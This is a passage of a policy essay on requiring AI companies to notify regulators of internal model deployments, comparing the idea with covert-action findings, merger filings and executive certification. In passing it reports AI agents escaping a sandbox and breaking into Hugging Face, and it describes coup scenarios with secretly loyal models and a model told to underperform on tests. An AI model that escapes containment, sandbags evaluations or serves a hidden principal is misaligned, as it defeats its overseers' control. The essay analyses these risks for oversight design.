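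The military rules show that a fixed deadline can get reports sent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Presidents have long questioned whether parts of it are constitutional, and have sometimes avoided reporting by arguing that an operation did not amount to hostilities. But they have also sent Congress more than a hundred reports, because even a president who disputes the law usually finds it easier to send one than to explain its absence.

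### Late reports and late approvals at a company

Section 3093 bans late approvals but still requires reports even when they are late. A law on AI notices should make the same distinction, because rejecting late filings would encourage companies that missed a deadline to stay silent.

Suppose that Tarrowby, the invented company in the specimen notice, lets its staff use T-7 on March 3, 2027, but files nothing until March 24. An honest late notice would give both dates, explain the delay and describe what T-7 had done in the meantime, and the regulator could act on that information. But suppose the company attaches a risk assessment that it wrote on March 20 but dated March 1. The facts about T-7 might still be accurate, but the regulator would wrongly believe that someone had considered the risks before 340 people got access to the model.

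A company might be tempted to backdate an assessment because California expects large developers to review the risks when they decide on extensive internal use. A backdated assessment would also help if the model harmed someone and a court asked what managers had considered beforehand.

The law should therefore give a late notice no effect before the day the company files it. Tarrowby would have 21 days of unreported use, regardless of the dates on its paperwork. It could and should still assess the risks late, but it would have to date the assessment truthfully.

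### When the company does not know

Some officials who misled Congress during Iran-Contra believed what they said. Langhorne Motley, an assistant secretary of state, assured Congress that the administration was not asking foreign governments to pay for the contras. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair, others in the administration had hidden the contributions from him. A chief executive could likewise sign a false notice in good faith, because the model may have done something that nobody at the company has noticed. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a deadline could not have made it report the break-in during that time.

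A company decides when to give its staff a model, so the deadline for reporting the start of internal use can run from the day it happens. But the deadline for reporting the model's own conduct can run only from when the company finds out about it.

This creates an incentive not to look. Elliott Abrams, Motley's successor, later said that he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". A federal rule could discourage the same habit at AI companies by borrowing New York's test for incidents, under which the reporting period begins once a company has enough information to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An alert that staff saw and dismissed might then be enough to start that period.

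Each report should also give the date of the event and the date of discovery. Over several reports, the gap between the two dates would show how well a company monitors its models. This would be a fairer measure than the number of incidents, because a company that monitors carefully will find more incidents.

An early report will sometimes be wrong, even if everyone who worked on it was honest. The first report should therefore be short and list what the company does not yet know. An error that the company promptly corrects should not count as an offense unless the company knew the original statement was false.

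### Upgrades that never seem large enough

Iran-Contra also shows how a deal can be structured to avoid a reporting threshold. Israel wanted to replace the missiles it had sent to Iran, but Congress had to be notified of any purchase worth more than $14 million. *Iran-Contra Affair* quotes North's notes, which give the solution as breaking the purchases "into lots of less than Cong[ressional] limit".

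An AI company could do the same with upgrades, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose a rule requires an update when a model's test score rises by 10%, and Tarrowby releases five internal upgrades that each raise T-7's score by 8%. Together they raise the score by about 47% (1.08⁵ − 1), which would take T-7 from completing 61% of the company's research tasks to about 90%. Tarrowby never has to file an update if the rule compares each version with the one before it. If the comparison is with the last version the company reported, it has to file at the second upgrade, when the gain reaches almost 17%.

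Comparing with the last reported version is the better rule. But it works only for changes that a test measures, so the company would still have to report any access that its earlier notice had ruled out. The CIA's interrogation program is a warning against describing a model's purpose too broadly. A notice that gave T-7's purpose as "research" could cover almost anything staff later asked the model to do.

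The opposite tactic is to treat many events as one. Under Cooper's reasoning, a series of arms sales could be a single undertaking that was not yet finished. Defenders of the program that Panetta canceled argued that it had never properly begun. A company could likewise describe months of internal use as one evaluation and promise to report when it was complete. Deadlines therefore should not depend on when the company considers a project finished or fully operational.

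### Which remedies would help?

A fixed deadline is the simplest remedy, but Congress failed to get one for covert action. Cooper objected that an arbitrary number of days might not suit a particular operation. His objection was reasonable for hostage cases, where lives might depend on secrecy for an unpredictable length of time. An AI developer would rarely have such a reason to hide a model's existence from a few cleared officials.

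If a company did need more time, the regulator should decide whether to grant it. The ten-day reviews in Reagan's directive were weak because the officials who wanted the delay also got to renew it. The Senate's 1988 bill was stricter. It would have let the president tell only four congressional leaders about the most sensitive operations, provided he personally reconsidered the restriction every week and explained it to them in writing. An AI law could apply a similar rule to details that a company wanted to leave out of a notice, such as a software flaw that engineers were still fixing. The chief executive would have to ask the regulator every week for permission to keep withholding the details, which would soon become more trouble than disclosing them.

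Time-stamped records would make backdating much harder. A company could keep a log of who approved each internal deployment and send the regulator a cryptographic hash of it every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but changing even one word produces a different code. If Tarrowby later produced a risk assessment dated March 1, the regulator could check whether the log from that day recorded it.

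A hash can show that a document existed by a certain day and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true or that the company logged everything. A hash would not have stopped Poindexter from tearing up the finding, but someone outside the White House would have known that a document was missing. Investigators in 1987 had to rely on the CIA's draft, some notes and Poindexter's own testimony. A copy held by the regulator would protect the notices themselves better than any hash.

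The last remedy is to treat companies more leniently when they quickly correct their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency has done this for decades. Under its audit policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine. The company must come forward before the government or someone else would have found the problem. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

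These conditions would suit AI notices. A company that discovered it had missed a filing could expect lenient treatment if it reported the lapse within a few days and before a journalist called about it. Leniency should also be limited, or a developer could file every notice three weeks late and apologize each time. Forgiving one lapse every year or two seems enough, and the late notice should still record how many days the regulator went uninformed.

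## How could the duty be enforced without control of a company's budget?

Congress enforces the finding requirement by barring agencies from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. A company funded by sales and investment doesn't need money from Congress, so a law on AI notices would have to rely on penalties and some independent way of discovering unreported models. The current state laws are weak on both. A stronger law could combine a daily fine tied to revenue with a quarterly statement, signed by the chief executive, that the company has filed every required notice.

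### The power to deny funds

The spending ban is in section 3094(c) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, next to the rules on findings. It covers money "appropriated for, or otherwise available to" any federal agency. Another subsection bars spending on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds, so Congress can also end an operation the president has properly approved.

In 1975 the CIA was arming two factions in Angola's civil war against a third that had Soviet and Cuban support. Members of Congress learned of the operation through reports required by the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, and that December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the operation's funding. Senator Dick Clark of Iowa then sponsored a broader ban on such aid, which became law in 1976. The operation wound down, and President Reagan approved new aid to Angolan rebels only after Congress repealed the Clark amendment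 in 1985.

The Boland amendments, named after Representative Edward Boland, worked less well. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money to overthrow Nicaragua's government. The administration kept funding the contras, saying it had other aims, such as stopping arms shipments to rebels in El Salvador. A year later Congress capped the funding at $24 million, and in October 1984 it banned any agency involved in intelligence from supporting the contras' war.

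The White House then ran the operation through the National Security Council staff, which some officials argued was not an intelligence agency, and looked for money elsewhere. The Iran-Contra committees counted $34 million from other countries, most of it from Saudi Arabia, and $2.7 million from private donors, besides profits from the arms sales to Iran. The ban carried no criminal penalty of its own.

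The words "otherwise available to" now extend the spending ban to money an agency gets from a donor. They less clearly cover money that a foreign government sends directly to a rebel army, although a finding must disclose whether outsiders will pay for an operation.

Reagan's officials had to seek money from Saudi Arabia to get around Congress's control of their budget. Congress has no such control over an AI company, whose customers and investors pay for its chips and staff. They have no reason to stop paying if a regulator hasn't received a document they may never have heard of.

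### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will file a notice when the expected penalty for not filing is greater than the gain. The condition is *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the omission, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from not filing.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under section 22757.15 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, the amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is about $190,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals a little over five minutes of their combined revenue.

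Suppose Tarrowby, the invented company in the specimen notice, has annual revenue of $20 billion. Its executives see a 5% chance that a notice about T-7 would lead officials to delay the model's release by a month, at a cost of $400 million. The expected gain from withholding the notice is therefore $20 million. There is no good figure for *p*, the chance of discovery, but financial fraud offers a rough guide. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of fraud at large American companies is detected. At that rate, a fine would have to exceed $60 million to deter Tarrowby. A $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if discovery were certain.

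This slightly understates California's penalties, since a company that missed four quarterly summaries might owe $4 million, and more if it also made false statements. The $1 million cap is high enough to deter a company that would stay silent only to save paperwork, but too low to deter one with something to hide.

New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to file the required disclosure statement can owe another $1,000 a day. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much revenue about every third of a second. The act gives private citizens no right to sue. However, the state's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, which might worry a company more than the fines.

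Europe's fines are much larger. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Tarrowby's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a one-in-three chance of paying that would easily outweigh its $20 million gain. But a company could argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it never sells.

### California's first cases

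No fine under SB 53 appears to be public, although the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misbehavior that its published framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that only models able to work independently for long periods needed those safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

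The second complaint came in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control.

An outsider could make both complaints by comparing public documents about released models, but nobody outside the company and the state could have noticed a missing confidential summary. So *p* is much lower for an internal model than for a public one, unless the law adds another way to discover the omission.

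Another limit is that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, though other companies may have had failures they did not disclose. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

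The state turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Bonta sued on November 16. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. That could cost the company far more than an SB 53 fine.

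According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports the company has published since the attack. No court has tested the state's account yet, but if the number is right, the state learned it only through an investigation that followed a public scandal. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Subpoenas are much less useful for finding an unknown problem than for following up a known one.

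### Seven substitutes

The table rates the main alternatives to budget control by whether they make discovery more likely or the consequences of being caught more severe. The ratings are judgments, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

| Substitute | Chance of discovery | Cost of being caught | Risk of abuse by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period with daily fines | Little change | Higher, if fines follow revenue | Moderate, if officials can extend the wait |
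| Signed certification | Slightly higher | Much higher for the signer | Low |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Higher | No change | Low |
| Resident examiners | Much higher | No change | Moderate |
| Government contracts | Slightly higher, through audits | Higher for companies that sell to the government | High |
| Reports from compute providers | Higher | No change | Moderate |
| Orders to halt use | No change | Much higher | High |

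### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. They must then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal, or longer if officials ask for more information. A company that never files, or takes control too early, can owe a fine for each day of the violation, with a maximum of $53,088 a day in 2025.

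There is good evidence that merger notices matter. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after Congress exempted many smaller mergers from the filing rule in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and companies bought more of their competitors. The exemption did not make any of these mergers legal, but it meant the authorities no longer heard about them in time.

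The fines probably explain little of this. The largest American penalty for taking control too early was $5.6 million, which three oil companies agreed to pay in January 2025. Large mergers are hard to hide because banks, lawyers and shareholders all take part, and few of them would help complete a deal that broke the filing rules.

An AI company can give its engineers a new model without a bank's help, so enforcement would have to depend more on the fine. Congress could set it at 10% of the company's average daily revenue for each day of unreported use. Tarrowby would owe about $5.5 million a day. The total would pass the $60 million needed to deter it after 11 days and reach almost $330 million after 60. A court might find that excessive for an honest oversight, which is another reason to reduce fines for companies that promptly report their own mistakes.

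A waiting period calls for more caution. Two working days would give the regulator time to read the notice and call the company, with little burden on anyone. But if officials could extend the wait whenever they had another question, as they can for mergers, the company would in effect need their permission to deploy.

### Certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the offense is willful.

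Making executives personally liable gives them more reason to file the notice, because an executive receives only part of the company's gain from silence but would serve the entire prison sentence. A company can also treat fines as a routine business expense, which it can't do with a prison term.

Prosecutors have found these cases hard. In the first major trial, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, even though five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Prosecutors had difficulty proving what Scrushy knew. They would face the same problem with an AI company, where a chief executive could plausibly blame engineers for leaving something out.

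Research on the law's wider effects is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach the same profit targets. The accounting scandals that preceded the law may also have made executives more careful, so the drop in manipulation can't all be attributed to the law.

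Investors reacted unevenly to the first certifications, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered in the summer of 2002. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' share prices rose when their executives certified before the deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no detectable effect across a broader group of companies. The difference might be because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to understand. If so, that is mildly encouraging for using certification at AI companies, which are even harder for outsiders to understand.

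Cohen and colleagues' findings suggest that AI companies would respond partly by moving work into forms that don't require notice, such as tests by very small teams. A rule that also covers risky tests would give companies fewer ways to do this.

Requiring a signature on each notice does nothing if a company never files one. Congress could also require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company has filed every required notice. An executive who hid a model would then have to lie in writing, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

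Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would penalize knowingly false statements and any failure to keep the required records. Without the second penalty, a company could destroy the evidence of a false statement, as Poindexter destroyed the December finding. ARI would protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith.

### Employees who report

An engineer who uses an unreported model every day is better placed to expose it than any official. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires companies to give staff who work on the most serious risks a notice of their rights, which those employees must acknowledge every year. But an employee whose company retaliates can win only a court order and legal fees under the act, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting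 Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These remedies do little for someone who has lost a career and valuable shares. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section at all.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may also differ from those industries in other ways that affect reporting.

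The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of penalties above $1 million. At the top rate, SB 53's maximum fine would yield $300,000, which many AI researchers earn in less than a year. A $60 million fine would yield between $6 million and $18 million. Larger fines would therefore also make violations more likely to be discovered.

A missing notice, like a leak, is more likely to be reported when more people know about the model. If each of the 340 employees using T-7 independently had a 1% chance of reporting a missing notice, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 97%. For a model with only 12 users, it would be about 11%. The first figure is surely too high because colleagues influence one another, but rewards and protection will work better for widely used models than for small secret projects.

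Employees can't report a missing notice if they don't know it is missing. Because the notices are confidential, most of Tarrowby's engineers would assume that the legal department had filed one. The regulator should issue a receipt number for each notice, and the company should have to display it wherever staff select a model. Anyone using a model without a number would know to ask why, and the number would reveal nothing about the notice's contents.

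### Examiners inside the company

ARI would give each developer its own oversight team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The government would rotate the examiners and restrict job moves between the oversight teams and the companies they examine. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

Of the substitutes for budget control, an on-site examiner is the strongest for finding an undisclosed model. An examiner with access to the records of what is running on a company's chips could compare them with its notices in an afternoon. The company could still mislabel a model or keep it on a separate system, but it would have to deceive someone who works in its offices.

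Banks under close supervision have still kept important information from their regulators. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives while dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. Senate investigators concluded in 2013 that the bank had told its regulator very little about the portfolio and had left its results out of some routine reports. Examiners can look at only a small part of a large company, and they tend to start with the parts it has described to them.

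Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after supervisors had seen many of its problems but had not forced the bank to fix them fast enough. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. An AI examiner who finds an unreported model will similarly need to back up the discovery with a fine or an order.

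Examiners could leak secrets, or become friendly with the company and overlook its lapses. They would also be expensive to hire because the companies they examine pay far more than the government does, so ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

### Government contracts

Federal purchasing is the closest thing the government has to control of a private company's budget. Congress could require every AI company that sells to the government to file notices about its internal models. If a contractor lied about these notices to get paid, the government could seek triple damages under the False Claims Act.

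Government contracts are too small to control the leading developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A $200 million contract would be 1% of Tarrowby's annual revenue. Contract terms would not bind a company that sold nothing to the government, such as Safe Superintelligence while it has no product.

Officials can also use contracts to punish a company for something unrelated to its notices. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year. When the Commerce Department restricted the company's models in June, some people suspected a connection, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.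 That suspicion is unproven, but a contract rule should let an agency cancel a contract only after the regulator has established, subject to appeal, that a notice was missing or false.

### Reports from compute providers

Frontier models run on large numbers of specialized chips, which many developers rent. A law could require the companies that rent out the chips to report how much computing power each developer uses. This would give the regulator information that does not come from the developer.

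Suppose the providers report that Tarrowby uses 200,000 chips, but its public products and the internal deployments in its notices account for only 150,000. The other 50,000 might be idle or training a model that nobody uses yet, so the gap doesn't prove that Tarrowby left a deployment out of its notices. But the regulator can ask what those chips are doing, which partly solves the problem of not knowing what to request.

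This idea has barely been tried in AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. American banks already report suspicious activity, but they file more than four million reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. Reports on a handful of AI developers would be much easier to manage.

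More importantly, the providers are not independent. Google and Meta own many of the data centers they use, so they would be reporting on themselves. Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. Providers also see how many chips a customer uses but may not know which model is running, and a small team could use a dangerous model without noticeably increasing total chip use. If the reporting rule covered too many customers, it would also give officials information about businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

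### Orders to halt use

The most powerful penalty is to stop a company from using its model. At Tarrowby's revenue, a one-day halt to all its products would hold up about $55 million in sales, or 55 times SB 53's maximum fine. Halting an internal model would cost less at first but would delay everything staff were building with it.

The federal government tried something close to this on Friday, June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. The order required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export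 rule was in effect a recall, and it restricted internal use as well.

The Commerce Department's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

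Such orders are normally private. Just Security notes that the department often sends similar unpublished letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, that the flaws it exposed were minor, and that other public models could also find them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the government's fear of foreign intelligence services. Without a published order or a hearing, outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

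On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. So the order lasted 18 days and ended in negotiations between the company and the officials who had imposed it.

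Only senior officials in offices named by Congress could issue ARI's emergency order. The order could halt development, internal use or release. It would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited hearing but lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. To keep the order in place, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

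Under that rule, the June order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless the government had gone to court. If it had, a judge could have examined the supposed flaw, in private if necessary. Three days is long enough to contain most emergencies but gives an official little time to use the order to extract concessions. The protection is weaker because courts often defer to the government on national security.

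Giving the regulator power to halt models can also discourage companies from filing honest notices. Let *h* be the chance that an honest notice leads to a halt, and *p* the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported model and halts it. Leaving fines aside, if a halt harms the company equally in both cases, filing is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *h*. For example, if the regulator halted one in three reported models, and found and halted only one in three hidden ones, companies would have no reason to file.

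If a company has filed an honest notice, the regulator should therefore need the evidence of imminent harm that ARI proposes before it can halt use of the model. If the company has knowingly hidden a model, the regulator should be able to halt its use until the company files a complete notice. A judge should be available within 72 hours to decide whether the omission was deliberate. Because the company could end the halt by filing, officials would have little to bargain over.

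## Would notices restrain insiders who meant to misuse a secret model?

A notice could restrain insiders who still need help from colleagues, because the colleagues would have to join in a lie or expose it. It would do much less against an executive whose AI systems had already replaced those colleagues, and people who worry about insiders seizing power mostly have that executive in mind.

### A coup without soldiers

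Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI better than top human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy could remove this check. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer could also train a "secret loyalty" into a model, so that it appears to serve its users while working for someone else. The model could then build the same loyalty into its successors. If those successors later ran military robots, the person they served could order a coup. A small group with sole access to a strong enough model might instead hack the military's machines.

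Such a group would have ample labor. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13) copies of an expert at once.

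All this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They make no claim about how many people would try to seize power, and they think the most plausible culprit would at first want much less than control of a country.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may plan to misuse it from the start, or they may drift into using it for personal ends. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but here the model could write propaganda and work out the scheme with hardly anyone else involved.

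A plan to misuse a secret model depends on secrecy because rivals, employees and governments could respond if they knew about the model. If several groups had equally strong AI, they could keep one another in check. Apollo points out that a company could pull far ahead through better software alone, without the new data centers that would alert outsiders. In its example, AI research systems raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so a year's progress takes six months (9^0.5 = 3). At that speed, the company would have made six months of progress at the old rate by the time of a notice's 90-day review.

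An executive would also have respectable reasons to ask for an unmonitored version of the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest productivity and legal liability. The executive could even instruct the model to do badly on tests so that colleagues and regulators would underestimate it.

### How a document could get in the way

Before the company uses the model, engineers have to supply the facts for the notice, lawyers have to check them, and the safety officer and chief executive both have to sign. Deeks expected a signature and a legal review to make officials more careful with government AI. At a company, each step would give someone a chance to ask why the chief executive needs an unmonitored copy. The executive could omit that copy from the notice, but several people might then know that the notice was false, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

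A filing rule also gives staff a simple ground for objecting. When John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned in November 1985 that the agency had supplied the name of its own airline for an arms shipment to Iran, he replied, "we can't do that without a Finding." Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* quotes this from McMahon's testimony to the Iran-Contra investigators. His objection came too late to stop the shipment, and it led to a retroactive finding that Poindexter later tore up. Still, McMahon could object by pointing to the missing document, without having to argue that the sale was unwise.

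*The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the CIA's relations with Congress, describes a less famous example. In 1994 the US ambassador to Croatia was asked whether Washington would object to Iranian arms crossing the country on their way to Bosnia, and he answered that he had "no instructions". The arms shipments grew, despite a United Nations embargo that the United States had promised to uphold. CIA officers worried that their government was running a covert action without telling them, and raised it with their superiors. The House intelligence committee later concluded that there had been no covert action, while the Senate committee could not agree on whether there had been one. Both committees praised the officers for raising the question.

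Outsiders who receive a notice can object, demand records, hold hearings or write a law. According to Snider, committees that dislike a covert action review it more often and more closely, and the CIA therefore tries to shape its proposals to avoid objections. AI companies would probably do the same. An executive might give up an unmonitored copy of a model because it would look bad in the notice, and no one outside the company would know that the notice had worked.

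### Objections that worked, and some that didn't

In the winter of 1982–83 the Reagan administration told the intelligence committees about a plan to overthrow Desi Bouterse, the military ruler of Suriname. Members objected, and the administration dropped it. In 1988 the Senate committee opposed a plan to help Panamanian officers remove Manuel Noriega, because the officers might kill him, and the administration dropped that plan too. Snider cites the Noriega dispute as one that was more about the details of the operation than its purpose. That is mildly encouraging for AI notices, which would consist almost entirely of such details.

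The objection had a downside. When a coup against Noriega failed in October 1989, the White House blamed limits Congress had put on it, and the United States invaded Panama two months later. A regulator who talked a company out of deploying a model could likewise be wrong.

A third case is harder to interpret. Time magazine reported in 2004 that lawmakers from both parties had questioned a finding under which the CIA would secretly help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election. The White House later said it had decided against such help and had given none. The New Yorker reported in 2005 that retired CIA officers and others outside the government had gone ahead with a similar effort. If that report was right, the lawmakers' objection only shifted the operation to people who didn't have to file findings.

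Other objections failed. In April 1961, President Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting on the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, heard him argue against it, and approved it anyway. In February 2003, Representative Jane Harman wrote to the CIA urging it to reconsider its plan to destroy a videotape of a detainee, but the agency destroyed its interrogation tapes in 2005. Harman's letter became public in 2008, and the CIA could not claim that nobody had warned it.

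These cases are few and probably unrepresentative, since the public usually hears about an objection only when someone leaks it. Nedal and Schramm's *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* looks for a broader pattern in covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. It uses the text of the Congressional Record to measure how much attention Congress paid to covert action, and argues that this attention made presidents more cautious, whatever the formal rules were. The attempts peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to a low in the mid-to-late 1970s and surged again under Reagan. The drop began before Congress first required findings in 1974, so the requirement can't have caused all of it.

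If they are right, a notice deters people only when somebody reads it and follows up. But their evidence comes from debate on the public record, while a regulator would have to press an AI company mostly in private. They also cite scholars who doubt that oversight works well. Even Michael Colaresi, whom they describe as more optimistic about legislatures' influence, suggests that strong oversight may not deter abuses because leaders learn to avoid exposure.

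### What filing can signal

A company's willingness to file might at least show that its leaders mean well. Patell and Guest consider the related question of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They suggest stricter reporting of covert action as one partial answer.

They reason that an aggressive government would gladly accept a loss today if that kept its rivals calm until it had overwhelming power. Accepting the loss therefore reveals little about a government's intentions, because a restrained government would do the same. A promise is more convincing if breaking it later would harm the government that made it. Stricter reporting could help a little, because a president who had to tell more members of Congress about a secret first strike would face more opposition at home.

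They see two reasons why this might not be enough. The gains from overwhelming power could far outweigh any penalty, and a government's intentions could change as that power came within reach. Both problems apply to a chief executive. The threat of prison might well stop someone who wanted to use a secret model to rig a merger, but it is less of a deterrent to someone who expects to control the prosecutors soon. And an executive who signs a notice sincerely may change their mind months later, or be replaced.

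Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the parties are uncertain, because a modest signal can then tip a decision. An insider who was unsure of success would similarly have more reason to fear a false statement on file, and most people who might be tempted are unsure, at least early on.

They also point out that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no others. A notice provides evidence about the model it names but hardly any that the company has no second model, which is why the chief executive's quarterly statement that every required notice has been filed matters so much.

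### A careless but honest company

Notices should work best when a company has no bad intentions but hasn't thought hard about its model. Suppose this is true of Tarrowby, the company in the specimen notice, and its model T-7. The notice reports that T-7 tried to leave its workspace in 2 of 400 trials, or 0.5%. Even at this low rate, if 340 employees each give T-7 ten tasks a day and it behaves at work as it did in the trials, Tarrowby should expect about 17 attempts a day (3,400 × 0.005).

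An engineer at the regulator could do that sum in a minute and ask whether Tarrowby's monitors could handle 17 alarms a day. The managers might never have done it, because one department ran the trials and another decided how many staff would get the model. In filling in the form, they would also learn that nobody had yet tested T-7's skills in biology.

The regulator would still miss whatever the company had missed. If Tarrowby's trials did not include the kind of task on which T-7 misbehaves, Tarrowby could honestly report everything it knew and its notice would still be wrong.

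### A rogue employee

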